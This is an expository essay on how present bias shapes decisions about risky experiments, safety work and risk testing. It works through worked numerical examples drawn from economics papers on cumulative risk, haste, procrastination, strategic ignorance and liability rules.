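A 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster may seem tolerable to a laboratory that takes it once. If a whole field takes 500 such risks, and they are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. For n independent risks, each with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

O'Donoghue and Rabin applied this formula to young people who smoke or have unprotected sex, and who may not learn for years whether they have already done the damage. They assumed the bad outcome can happen only once. Each step therefore adds less risk than the one before, because an earlier step may already have caused the outcome. After 500 steps, the next one adds only about 0.61 in 1,000 to the total risk.

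A single step with a benefit of 100 and an expected loss of 120 is not worth taking. Yet 500 such steps bring benefits of 50,000 and a 39.4 per cent chance of losing 120,000, which is an expected loss of about 47,200. The programme as a whole looks worthwhile, provided that the disaster can happen only once and leaves the earlier benefits intact. Escaped pathogens, however, could cause several pandemics. If every escape does the full damage again, the expected loss is 500 × 120 = 60,000, which exceeds the benefits. Anyone assessing a long series of experiments therefore has to decide whether the harm can recur, as well as how likely it is each time.

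By the same arithmetic, a present-biased person who expects to give in many times may conclude that the harm will probably happen anyway, and so give in now. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that after roughly 1/p steps, raising the danger of each step reduces the extra risk from taking one more. At 1 in 1,000 per step, that point comes after about 1,000 steps, so such fatalism has little justification in a field that has taken only a few.

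People may also misjudge how quickly risks add up. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a 1993 study by Linville, Fischer and Fischhoff, in which college students greatly overestimated the chance of catching HIV from one sexual encounter but thought ten encounters were hardly more dangerous than one. At such low risks, ten encounters are nearly ten times as dangerous. Someone who made the same mistake about experiments might worry a lot about the first and hardly at all about the fiftieth.

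Humanity must survive every catastrophic threat, so its chances of surviving separate threats also multiply. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked people to divide an imaginary 100 million dollars among projects to reduce three separate threats. Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. For example, if humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one threat and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another, raising the 4 to 9 does more good than raising the 40 to 80. The first change makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent, and the second makes it 3.2 per cent. The experiments did not involve present bias, but they suggest that even a perfectly patient board could misallocate its safety budget.

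### When the probability may be wrong

A calculation of p can itself contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but the argument behind that estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when the argument is flawed, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in a million, so the true risk is about a thousand times the reported one. For the company that could earn 10 million dollars, the expected loss rises from 10,000 dollars to just over 10 million. Without present bias, the company should narrowly refuse. With a beta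 of 0.7, it counts only about 7 million dollars of the loss and goes ahead.

Serious flaws are at least as common as this example assumes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also describe Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and a Japanese fisherman died.

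The collider at Brookhaven had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety argument in 2005. The argument relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years. But nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below 1 in a trillion per year. The conclusion therefore held, but physicists had relied on the flawed argument without noticing the problem.

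Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because when a report already puts the risk at 1 in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. A more serious difficulty is that the formula shows the decision depends on how likely disaster is if the argument fails, and nobody knows that probability. If it is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk in the example is only 2 in a billion, and the company can go ahead comfortably.

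It is often easier to work backwards from the break-even probability, as Ord and colleagues did for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They argued that someone should give a reason for thinking it was that low, but did not claim that it was higher.

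The same method works when experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts the company's risk at 1 in a billion and another at 1 in 1,000. Because the expected loss is proportional to p, the company should average the two figures, weighting each by how likely that expert is to be right. It should go ahead only if it gives the second expert less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. This gives pessimists a lot of influence, and anyone can invent a frightening number. Ord and colleagues answer a similar worry, that an everyday action such as dropping a pencil might destroy the world. If there is no plausible way for the action to do this, not doing it seems just as dangerous, and the two risks cancel out. A pessimist's estimate should therefore get appreciable weight only if the pessimist can describe how the disaster would happen.

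A decision-maker should also check how p was derived. Dar and colleagues' 2 in 100 million was an upper limit, and the true risk from strangelets may well have been zero. Kent advises asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk were exactly at the limit. If not, the limit alone is not enough reassurance, though it may be when combined with other arguments. Some figures have even less support. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found no calculation that could have produced such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up.

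Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. Both can reduce the uncertainty, but independent arguments help most. Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider would not create a dangerous black hole. They argued that any such black hole would quickly evaporate. If one didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done visible damage. They also used the survival of dense stars to argue that even a stable, uncharged black hole would not consume the Earth in any relevant time. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and shared no assumptions, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1 in a billion. Arguments about the same physics nearly always share some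 assumptions, so the real gain is smaller.

Ord and colleagues also warn that people who want a particular answer tend to build models that produce it. A team can guard against this by calculating its break-even probability, with beta and s both set to 1, before anyone estimates the risk. This is possible because the benefit and the size of the loss do not depend on that estimate.

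## Acting too early and postponing safety work

The calculations so far treat a risky step as a single choice on a fixed date. In practice, a laboratory that holds back today can usually go ahead next month, and a company that skips a safety test can still run it later. Decision-makers therefore have to predict what they will do later, and that prediction affects what they do now. It can lead one person to take a dangerous step that seems a net loss even at the time, and another to put off an easy precaution indefinitely.

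### Acting today to forestall tomorrow's decision

Brocas and Carrillo, in *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (1998; journal version 2005), found that a person aware of their own present bias may knowingly take an irreversible step at a loss to stop their later self from taking it. They also had impulse buying and endangered species in mind.

Suppose a researcher with a beta of 0.7 can take a step worth 100 today or tomorrow, but not later. The expected loss is 145 if the researcher acts today, but better equipment will reduce it to 120 tomorrow. If the researcher waits, they will value the step tomorrow at 100 − 0.7 × 120 = +16 and take it.

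| Outcome | Value to today's self | Value with beta set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Act today | 100 − 0.7 × 145 = −1.5 | −45 |
| Act tomorrow | 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14 | −20 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 |

Today's self would prefer that the step never happen, and would give up as much as 1.5 to rule it out. If that isn't possible, today's self chooses to act now, valued at −1.5, over acting later, valued at −14, even though acting today is more dangerous. Acting today lets the researcher enjoy the benefit at its full weight of 100 instead of 70, and this gain of 30 outweighs the extra expected loss of 25, which counts for only 17.5.

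A naive researcher does less damage here, losing 20 by the long-run standard, while a sophisticated one loses 45. The naive researcher waits today because they expect to refuse tomorrow, but then they give in.

The same reasoning can lead the researcher to act many days earlier. Suppose the expected loss was 185 yesterday. The researcher could foresee acting today, which was worth 0.7 × (100 − 145) = −31.5 from yesterday's perspective. Acting at once was worth 100 − 0.7 × 185 = −29.5, so the researcher would have acted yesterday. Each earlier day can add as much as 100 × (1 − 0.7)/0.7, or about 43, to the expected loss the researcher will accept. With a beta of 0.95, each day adds at most about 5, but twenty days can add more than 100.

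O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate this unravelling with a coupon for one cinema visit. The films on four successive Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13, and present-biased viewers have a beta of 0.5. An unbiased viewer waits for the best film. A naive present-biased viewer intends to wait but gives in on the third Saturday, because 8 is more than half of 13. A sophisticated one foresees this, so they would settle for the film worth 5 on the second Saturday. They foresee that too, so they use the coupon on the first Saturday for the film worth 3.

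O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when rewards come first, even a tiny bias can cause a sophisticated person severe losses, while a naive person's loss shrinks along with the bias. They suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour could interrupt the unravelling, as it does in some repeated two-player games. But cooperation in those games still tends to break down near the end, so some of the loss would probably remain.

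### What the decision-maker learns by waiting

In *A Theory of Haste*, the result depends on how much information arrives during a delay. Suppose the researcher's estimate of the expected loss is 145 today, and a test result tomorrow will change it to 120 or 170 with equal probability. Tomorrow's self will act if the figure is 120 and refuse if it is 170. Today's self values acting tomorrow at −14 if the figure is 120, so waiting is worth half of that, or −7. Acting today is worth −1.5, so today's self prefers to act now.

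A more informative test could change the estimate to either 40 or 250. Tomorrow's self would then act only if the estimate was 40, and today's self would approve, valuing the step at 0.7 × (100 − 40) = 42. Waiting is now worth 21, so today's self waits. With these numbers, waiting becomes the better choice once the test can move the estimate by about 41 in either direction. With no news at all, tomorrow's self would value the step at the same −1.5 and refuse, so today's self would have no reason to act first.

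Brocas and Carrillo conclude that people start only worthwhile projects if they learn enough by waiting. If they learn little, waiting can have a negative value, and they may start projects they expect to lose from.

A week without an incident reveals almost nothing about a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. A pause is therefore more likely to keep a team from acting too early if someone uses it to run a test that could change the decision, and if the team wants to know the result.

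### Trusting one's later decisions

*On Rush and Procrastination* extends the model to a choice with no final date. In each period, the person learns the cost of acting at that time, which is drawn afresh from the same distribution, and decides whether to act or wait. The best strategy is to act whenever the cost is no higher than some cutoff c*. If x is the immediate benefit and F(c*) is the chance that a period's cost falls at or below the cutoff, then c* satisfies:

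x − βδc* = βδF(c*) × (x − δE[c | c ≤ c*]) / (1 − δ + δF(c*))

The left side is the value of acting when the cost equals the cutoff. The right side is the value of waiting for a later self to act, where E[c | c ≤ c*] is the average cost that later selves accept. Brocas and Carrillo define rush as a cutoff above x/(βδ), which means the person sometimes acts even though acting looks like a loss that day. For a benefit of 100, a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, that limit is about 143.

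Because the cutoff appears on both sides, more than one value can solve the equation. Suppose the expected loss from an experiment is 90 in half of all months and 150 in the other half, depending on which staff and equipment are available. In a bad month, acting is worth 100 − 0.7 × 150 = −5. Two patterns of behaviour are then possible:

- **Patient:** The researcher expects later selves to hold out for a good month. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (100 − 90) = +7, so the researcher waits too. The cutoff is about 133.
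- **Hasty:** The researcher expects later selves to act in any month, at an average expected loss of 120. Waiting is worth 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14, so the researcher acts. The cutoff is about 163.

Each pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that no self gains by departing from it while the others follow it. The same person, with the same beta and facing the same danger, may end up in either one, depending on whether they trust their later selves to wait. Every self prefers the patient pattern, so the Pareto criterion can rank the two, although it could not rank accepting the loan against refusing it.

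Researchers who trust themselves to be patient later may still act too early if even the good months are too dangerous. If the expected loss is 130 in a good month and 150 in a bad one, waiting for a good month is worth 0.7 × (100 − 130) = −21. Acting in a bad month is worth −5, so the researcher acts then, however patient they expect to be later. Brocas and Carrillo likewise find that, depending on the numbers, both equilibria may involve rush, or neither may.

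They suggest that people can benefit from building a reputation with themselves for patience. A laboratory head who has cancelled dangerous experiments before has some reason to expect to cancel them again. But the model does not explain how such a reputation forms, because each self's decision depends only on the current cost, not on what earlier selves did.

The model also fits some dangers better than others. Staffing and equipment may vary from month to month, but the danger of publishing a particular pathogen's genetic sequence does not change at random each time someone considers doing so.

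A later project also changes the incentives. Brocas and Carrillo show that if a person must finish one task before starting another, and expects to rush the second, they are more patient with the first. This is because finishing the first task brings the mistake of rushing the second closer. Someone who expects to handle the second task well has an incentive to finish the first sooner, because they can then start something worthwhile.

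### Immediate credit and revenue over time

In these models, the whole benefit arrives at once. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, show how much this assumption matters. In their model, an entrepreneur can pay a one-time fixed cost to start a project whose value rises and falls unpredictably. An unbiased entrepreneur waits until the project is worth well over its cost, often twice as much, because waiting may help them avoid a bad investment.

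If a project pays a lump sum on the day of investment, present bias makes entrepreneurs invest earlier. They give less weight to a payoff that a later self will collect, so they have less reason to wait. Sophisticated entrepreneurs invest earliest because they also foresee that their later selves will invest too soon. In one numerical example, the unbiased entrepreneur waits for a profit of 1.88, while the sophisticated one invests at 0.747.

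Grenadier and Wang's entrepreneurs do not invest at a loss, because the cost and the payoff arrive together. Their mistake is to give up the chance to learn more before committing themselves, which is milder than the mistake Brocas and Carrillo's entrepreneurs make.

If the project pays a stream of income forever, present bias delays the investment instead, and the naive entrepreneur waits longest. The entrepreneur pays the cost today, but later selves receive most of the income. For example, a product that costs 100 to launch and earns 160 immediately is worth +60, whatever the entrepreneur's beta. If it earns 40 immediately and 40 in each of the next three periods, an entrepreneur with a beta of 0.7 values the income at 40 + 0.7 × 120 = 124, and the launch at only +24. Grenadier and Wang note that for a stream of some intermediate length, the two effects cancel and the sophisticated entrepreneur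 invests at the same time as an unbiased one.

One theory of present bias distinguishes property developers who sell a building on completion from those who keep it and collect rent. It predicts that developers who sell will build too soon, and press reports blamed such developers for a glut of American offices. That is weak evidence for present bias, since competition between developers could also have caused the glut.

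Spreading out the reward has a similar effect on dangerous steps. If only 25 of the 100 in the standing example arrives immediately and the other 75 comes later, the step is worth 25 − 0.7 × (120 − 75) = −6.5, and the researcher refuses. The researcher goes ahead only if at least 47 of the 100 arrives immediately.

Publication credit probably comes mostly at once, at least for scientists who care more about the pride of publishing than about later promotions. They have already done most of the work by the time they submit a paper.

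Subscription revenue is closer to a stream, and present bias alone might even delay such a product, especially if the company must spend heavily before launch. Founders who can sell their start-up as soon as the product is released are more like the developer who sells the building. Present bias therefore explains a hasty publication more convincingly than the hasty launch of a subscription service, unless the launch also brings a large immediate reward such as public acclaim.

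### Postponing safety work

Safety work usually requires effort before it brings any benefit. Suppose fixing a fault involves tedious work with a burden of 10, and each week of delay adds 1 to the expected harm. An unbiased team compares 10 today with 11 next week and does the work today. To a team with a beta of 0.7, the burden and added harm of waiting a week seem to total only 0.7 × (10 + 1) = 7.7, so it postpones. If the team is naive, it expects to do the work next week, but then it makes the same comparison and postpones again. After a year, avoiding a task with a burden of 10 has added 52 to the expected harm.

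The team never decides to leave the fault alone. It would rather do the work today than wait five weeks, because 0.7 × (10 + 5) = 10.5, which is more than the 10 for doing it today. Sophistication helps here, because a team that knows "next week" may never come does the work within four weeks, the longest delay it will tolerate.

O'Donoghue and Rabin make the same point with a version of the four-film example in which the person must miss one film to write a report. With a beta of 0.5, the sophisticated person misses the film worth 5, while the naive person keeps postponing the report and misses the one worth 13.

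They prove that when costs come first, an arbitrarily small bias can cause a naive person severe losses, because many small delays add up. In the fault example, any beta below 10/11 (about 0.91) leads to endless delay. The beta of 0.89 that Augenblick and colleagues found for work would therefore cause endless delay, but it would not produce a reversal in the standing example. Based on these numbers, weak present bias is more likely to delay a precaution than to start a dangerous experiment.

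O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, give the general condition. A fully naive person facing a single task does it only if:

v/c ≥ (1 − βδ)/(βδ)

Here c is the cost of the task and v is the benefit it brings in each later period. With a beta of 0.7 and a delta of 1, a fix that costs 10 units must prevent at least 4.3 units of expected harm per week for a naive team to do it now instead of next week. The total benefit over many years does not appear in the condition because the team thinks waiting will lose only one week of benefit.

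Whether the team postpones the work therefore depends on how often it can. With a beta of 0.95, a team that chooses between this week and next sees waiting as a loss of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45. This is more than the loss of 10 from doing the work now, so the team does it now. If it can instead postpone one day at a time, each day adds only about 0.14 of harm. Waiting then seems to be a loss of only 0.95 × 10.14 ≈ 9.6, so the team puts the work off every day.

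O'Donoghue and Rabin show that any underestimate of one's future bias, however small, can cause endless delay in some situation. Suppose the team's true beta is 0.7, but it expects a beta of 0.75 from next week onwards. It predicts that it will then tolerate a delay of at most three weeks, so it expects to fix the fault within four weeks. Today it will accept a four-week delay, so it waits. When the expected week arrives, it again accepts a delay of up to four weeks, and the fault remains unfixed.

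Adding a better option can make the delay worse. Suppose the team, on a project that will run for years, can apply a patch that costs 2 and prevents 1 of expected harm per week, or carry out an overhaul that costs 10 and prevents 1.5. If only the patch were available, the team would apply it today, because waiting a week would seem to cost 0.7 × (2 + 1) = 2.1, which is more than 2. When the overhaul is also available, the team prefers it but postpones it, because waiting a week seems to cost 0.7 × (10 + 1.5) = 8.05, which is less than 10. The team also skips the patch, since it expects to need it for only a week, so the fault remains unfixed.

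O'Donoghue and Rabin find that people may procrastinate more over important goals than over minor ones, because greater importance leads them to plan a more ambitious solution, which they then postpone. This does not always happen. When only one fix is possible, a larger benefit makes a naive person more likely to carry it out. Still, a project's high stakes do not guarantee that its safety work will be done promptly.

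Sophisticated people may also delay. Brocas and Carrillo describe an equilibrium in which such people do a worthwhile task in each period only with some probability. This probability falls if the task's cost and benefit both increase but doing it today is worth the same as before. The person doing the task is no worse off by their own current reckoning, but other people may be exposed to danger in the meantime.

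Sharing work can make people even less likely to do it. In Brocas and Carrillo's model, two sophisticated people must each finish their part before either benefits. If both follow the same strategy, with a beta of 0.7 and a delta close to 1, neither starts when the effort of doing their part exceeds about 45 per cent of the benefit each would receive. Someone working alone would eventually do the task as long as the effort was below nearly 70 per cent of the benefit. A safety fix that depends on two departments may therefore fail even when each would have completed it alone.

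In Winkler's (2009) model in *Now or Never*, nobody ever invests in environmental protection unless decision-makers can commit themselves in advance, even though every generation thinks investing is best in the long run. This holds whether the decision-makers are naive or sophisticated.

Foresight can fail to prevent delay. Suppose a measure costs 10 today and prevents a single harm of 12 later, however long people wait before taking it. Today's decision-maker counts the harm as 8.4 and refuses to take the measure, but would like the next decision-maker to take it, because that is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 today. The next decision-maker reasons in the same way. The faulty system was different because the team preferred fixing it today to never fixing it. Here, each decision-maker prefers never acting to acting today, so knowing that later ones will refuse does not change the decision.

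Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, offers a partial solution. Policymakers whose preferences change over time can benefit from investing in technology that influences later decisions. If a new tool reduced the cost of the protective measure from 10 to 8, the next decision-maker would adopt the measure, because 8 is less than the discounted benefit of 8.4. To today's decision-maker, the tool is worth 0.7 × (12 − 8) = 2.8, twice what it would be worth if the next decision-maker were going to act anyway. Someone who foresees later reluctance therefore has an extra reason to invest now in reducing the cost of safety work.

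### Conditions behind these results

A person needs some self-knowledge to forestall a later self, but they don't have to be fully sophisticated. If the researcher facing an expected loss of 145 today and 120 tomorrow expects tomorrow's beta to be 0.9, they predict a value of 100 − 0.9 × 120 = −8. They expect to refuse tomorrow, so they wait today. If they expect a beta of 0.75, they predict +10 and expect to give in tomorrow, so they act today. Expecting a beta of 0.75 was also enough to make the team with a true beta of 0.7 postpone the safety fix for ever, so the same slightly naive person can both take a dangerous step too early and never take the precaution.

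O'Donoghue and Rabin doubt that people learn quickly from experience that they procrastinate, or that they apply the lesson to new cases, since people who know they are usually too optimistic about finishing projects often remain optimistic about the current one. An outside deadline can end the delay even if people don't learn this.

Forestalling also makes sense only if acting today uses up the opportunity. If the researcher could take the step today and again tomorrow, acting today would bring a total of −1.5 − 14 = −15.5, which is worse than waiting. The model fits the publication of a dangerous result fairly well, because a result can be first published only once. It fits poorly for a laboratory that runs many similar experiments or a company that releases a new AI model every few months, although ordinary present bias can still make each experiment or release attractive on the day. Procrastination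 on safety work does not depend on irreversibility.

This kind of haste and delay can also occur without present bias. *Option Exercise with Temptation* (Miao, 2004) derives both from a model in which preferences never change but resisting an immediate reward takes effort. Suppose resisting a step lowers a person's utility by 30 a day for two days, while taking it ends the temptation but lowers utility by 45 overall. Resisting on both days would lower utility by 60, so the person takes the step on the first day. In Miao's model, investors with little self-control may likewise take on projects that lose money.

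All these models also treat the decision-maker as one person, or as a company that behaves like one. Grenadier and Wang think professional management may make firms less present-biased than individual entrepreneurs, but acknowledge that little research has tested this.

Leadership can also change between one date and the next. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that politicians may approve wasteful stadiums because they expect their successors to build them anyway, although they also find that rivalry over a single project can reduce haste. Present bias may not be needed to explain the rush when someone else will make the later decision. Suppose a departing laboratory head has no present bias (a beta of 1), counts the whole loss, and expects their successor to run the experiment tomorrow and take all the credit. Running it today is worth 100 − 145 = −45 to the head, while leaving it to the successor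 is worth −120, so the head runs it today.

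## Choosing not to learn how dangerous a project is

A present-biased team may prefer not to test a dangerous step even when it has time to. Tests cost money and take time, but such a team can also have a reason to refuse a free, instant test, which a patient person acting alone never has.

To see why, let P(r) be the chance of a test result r, and U(a, r) the value of taking action a when the result is r:

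- **Value of testing first:** Σ P(r) × max U(a, r)
- **Value of deciding untested:** max Σ P(r) × U(a, r)

The expected payoff from deciding after seeing a result is never smaller than from deciding without it, because the person can still do whatever they would have done otherwise. Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) note in *Information Avoidance* that this can fail when other people are involved. For example, a union leader may bargain better without having asked the members how low an offer they would accept.

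Under present bias, the earlier self decides whether to test, but the later self sees the result and acts on its own preferences, in effect as another person. Galanis (2021) proves, for a broad class of preferences over money, that a person always welcomes more information if and only if they meet one half of the usual definition of consistency. That half requires, roughly, that whatever they would prefer after learning that an event has happened, they also preferred beforehand. The loan example violates this condition.

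### Ignorance that restrains a later self

Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, studied a person who can enjoy something now that may harm them later, and who can learn the size of the harm for free. They showed that a present-biased person may deliberately stop learning about it. Golman and colleagues cite their example of non-smokers who overestimate the danger of smoking. These people may avoid learning the true risk for fear that a lower figure would tempt them to start.

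The same can happen with a research step. Suppose a researcher with a beta of 0.7 can take a step worth 100 next month, and currently puts the expected later loss at 150. Without more information, they will refuse on the day, because 100 − 0.7 × 150 = −5. A free test would change the estimate to 120 or 180 with equal probability. At 180 they would still refuse, but at 120 they would go ahead. Today they value going ahead at 120 as 0.7 × (100 − 120) = −14. Since the test has a one-half chance of leading to this, it is worth −7 today, and the researcher declines it.

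A test that could move the estimate by more than 50 in either direction would be welcome, because a good result would make the step worth taking by today's standard too. A test that moved the estimate by less than about 7 would change nothing, so only tests between these two sizes do harm.

In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, every self is better off with some ignorance than with full learning. This doesn't hold for this single step, because the self who can act after a result of 120 gains 16 from learning.

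Foreseeing their later choices can also make people want a test. In the standing example, the expected loss is 120 and, without a test, the researcher goes ahead on the day, which the planning self values at −14. If a test changed the estimate to 90 or 150, the researcher would go ahead only at 90, when the step is worthwhile. The planning self values this at +3.5, so they would arrange the test. Whether they want a test depends on what the later self would do without one.

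### Refusing a test to keep a project going

Chemarin and Orset (2008), in *Innovation and Information Acquisition Under Time Inconsistency and Uncertainty*, applied the idea to an innovator whose project may harm people's health or the environment. Their model has three periods:

- **Period 0:** The innovator invests in the project, and may also pay for research into its dangers. More spending buys a more accurate result.
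- **Period 1:** The innovator sees any result, then either stops and immediately recovers part of the outlay (the salvage value D) or continues.
- **Period 2:** A continued project pays a return R. An accident may happen, costing the innovator K if they continued and a smaller sum K′ if they stopped.

With delta at 1, the later self continues if the probability of an accident is below:

θ̂ = (βR − D) / (β(K − K′))

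A lower beta, meaning stronger present bias, reduces this threshold because the salvage value arrives immediately, while the return comes later. Present-biased innovators therefore stop too readily by their own long-run standards. Present bias has the opposite effect on a researcher who takes a risky step because the reward is immediate.

Suppose stopping a project yields a salvage value of 60, while continuing yields a return of 100 but risks an accident that would cost 100. A free and fully reliable test is equally likely to show a 20 per cent chance of an accident (a bad result) or no chance (a good result). Expected damages from continuing are 20 after a bad result, 0 after a good one and 10 without a test. With a beta of 0.7, the later self continues only if the chance of an accident is below about 14 per cent. With a beta of 1, the limit would be 40 per cent.

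| Situation | Later self's value of continuing | Later self's value of stopping | Later self's choice | Value of that choice to the earlier self, before discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.7 × 90 = 63 | 60 | Continue | 90 |
| Bad result | 0.7 × 80 = 56 | 60 | Stop | 60 |
| Good result | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 60 | Continue | 100 |

After a bad result, the earlier self would rather continue, which is worth 80, than stop, which is worth 60, but foresees that the later self will stop. Testing is therefore worth 80, the average of 60 and 100, while not testing is worth 90. Discounting reduces these values to 56 and 63, so the innovator would give up as much as 7 to avoid a free test.

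Strategic ignorance, which may not be a mistake, requires a sophisticated innovator, meaning one who accurately predicts their own present bias. A naive innovator expects to continue after a bad result, so they see no harm in testing, but they then abandon the project if the news is bad. Even an innovator who expects a beta of 0.76 instead of the true 0.7 accepts the test, because 0.76 × 80 = 60.8.

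Chemarin and Orset consider such ignorance incautious, since it exposes the public to an accident that stopping would have prevented. But if the innovator bears the whole loss, finishing the project is worth more than stopping, even after a bad result. The public has better reason to object when the innovator counts only part of the harm. Suppose a bad result means expected damages of 80 to the world, of which the innovator counts 20. The untested project is then worth 100 − 40 = 60 to everyone together, while testing and stopping after a bad result is worth 80. The innovator avoids the test because they foresee that impatience would make them stop after a bad result, though stopping would also have protected the public.

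For the innovator to refuse a free test, the bad news also has to be only moderately bad. In this example, the two selves disagree when expected damages after a bad result are between about 14 and 40. Above 40, both would stop. If there is a 1 in 5 chance of a result that means damages of 60, testing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 and ignorance is worth 88, so the innovator accepts the test. An innovator who counted all the damage from a catastrophe would nearly always accept, because expected damages after a bad result would be far above 40. A company that could pay for only a small part of the damage might count a catastrophe as 20 and refuse.

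### Tests that are costly or unreliable

Present bias discourages costly tests, as it does other safety work. The test worth an extra 4 in the last example is worth only 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 to a present-biased innovator. If it cost 3 today, a patient innovator would buy it and a present-biased one would not. Chemarin and Orset find that present-biased innovators who buy research buy less of it than patient ones do.

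A test is worth paying for only if it is accurate enough to change the later self's decision. With a 1 in 5 chance of damages of 60, a later self with a beta of 0.7 stops the project after a bad result if the test is right more than 56 per cent of the time. A patient later self is less eager for the salvage value, and stops only if the test is right more than 89 per cent of the time.

Chemarin and Orset conclude that innovators who are present-biased today but will be patient later may be even more likely to stay ignorant, because the accuracy they need costs more than they are willing to pay. However, future patience removes the motive for refusing a free test. In the table's example, a patient later self would continue after a bad result, as the earlier self wants.

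### Liability and the decision to test

Chemarin and Orset compared three legal rules by whether they lead the innovator to test and to act on the result.

Under strict liability, the innovator pays for all the damage the project causes. The model includes this rule, and the innovator in the table still refuses the test. Chemarin and Orset therefore call the rule inefficient. They treat more caution as always better, although in the table the innovator who pays for all the damage does more good by finishing the project.

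Under a negligence rule, an innovator who spends a required minimum on research escapes liability. Chemarin and Orset find that present-biased innovators pay for the research and then continue whatever it shows, because they no longer have to pay for an accident. A patient innovator seems likely to continue too, although Chemarin and Orset think it would stop after a bad result. In their example, continuing without liability is worth 100 and stopping is worth 60, so a patient innovator has even less reason to stop than a present-biased one. Chemarin and Orset propose adding a state-supervised commitment by the firm to take the research into account, and some such condition seems necessary for patient firms too.

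Under limited liability, the innovator pays at most what the project brings in. Chemarin and Orset find that the innovator then never tests and always continues, whatever their beta. An accident wipes out the return or the salvage value, so with the numbers above and an accident probability of θ, continuing is worth 0.7 × 100 × (1 − θ) = 70(1 − θ) and stopping is worth 60(1 − θ). Continuing is better at any θ below 1, so no test result could change the innovator's decision.

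This assumes that an accident is just as likely if the project is stopped. If stopping removed the danger, the innovator would compare 70(1 − θ) with 60 and stop when θ exceeded 1 in 7. The difference hardly matters for rare catastrophes. If the worst possible test result would put the risk at only 1 in 1,000, an innovator who can lose only the project's own income continues whether or not stopping removes the danger.

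### The case for compulsory tests

Brocas and Carrillo (2004), in *Entrepreneurial Boldness and Excessive Investment*, found a similar motive among entrepreneurs, who may turn down free information about their chances of success to avoid losing their nerve. Suppose a venture will cost 60 next month and return 100 later. With a beta of 0.7, the entrepreneur will launch it, because next month the return will be worth 70 to them, 10 more than the cost. A free market study would change the expected return to 80 or 120, with equal probability. At 80, next month's self would value the return at only 56, less than the cost, and put the launch off, though today's self still wants it. Today's self therefore values launching without the study at 0.7 × 40 = 28, and commissioning the study at only half of 0.7 × 60, or 21.

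Brocas and Carrillo conclude that an economy of such people invests too much, and that low interest rates encourage blind investment. An earlier version, *Entry Mistakes, Entrepreneurial Boldness and Optimism*, adds that bold and realistic entrepreneurs can coexist and do equally well. Rash ventures therefore do not prove that the people behind them are natural optimists.

In the 2004 model, requiring all entrepreneurs to get the information before investing may lower interest rates and leave every one of them better off. One possible reason is that lenders charge all borrowers for the failures of those who invested blindly, so each entrepreneur benefits from staying ignorant but loses when others do the same. The argument for compulsion is more direct for dangerous projects, because the people at risk never agreed to let the innovator stay ignorant. In the example where the world's damages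 were 80, a compulsory test would be worth 20 to everyone combined.

Chemarin and Orset point to the European Union's REACH rules on chemicals, which combine strict liability with a duty on manufacturers and importers to gather information about the risks of their substances. The duty addresses the weakness of strict liability in Chemarin and Orset's model, where a strictly liable innovator can still choose not to learn about the risks.

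Compulsory tests can also do harm. The researcher who put the expected loss at 150 was going to refuse the step, but after a test they might have been tempted to take it. Compulsory tests are safest where the project will go ahead unless someone finds a problem. They may also prevent good projects from starting. If the innovator in the table had to invest 62, the project would be worth 63 − 62 = +1 to them untested and 56 − 62 = −6 with a compulsory test.

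A rule also cannot make people take in what they learn. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, describe how people who want to stay motivated respond to bad news by questioning the messenger's motives, looking for contrary evidence or not thinking about it again. This helps them persevere, but they may persist when they should withdraw. It also makes good news less believable. A laboratory head whose staff never report bad results cannot be sure that the good ones mean much.

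### Whether laboratories and firms do this

A skipped test is weak evidence of strategic ignorance, because the team may have skipped it to save money. Golman and colleagues call information avoidance "active" only when people know the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. Several experiments have found active avoidance, though none involved a dangerous project.

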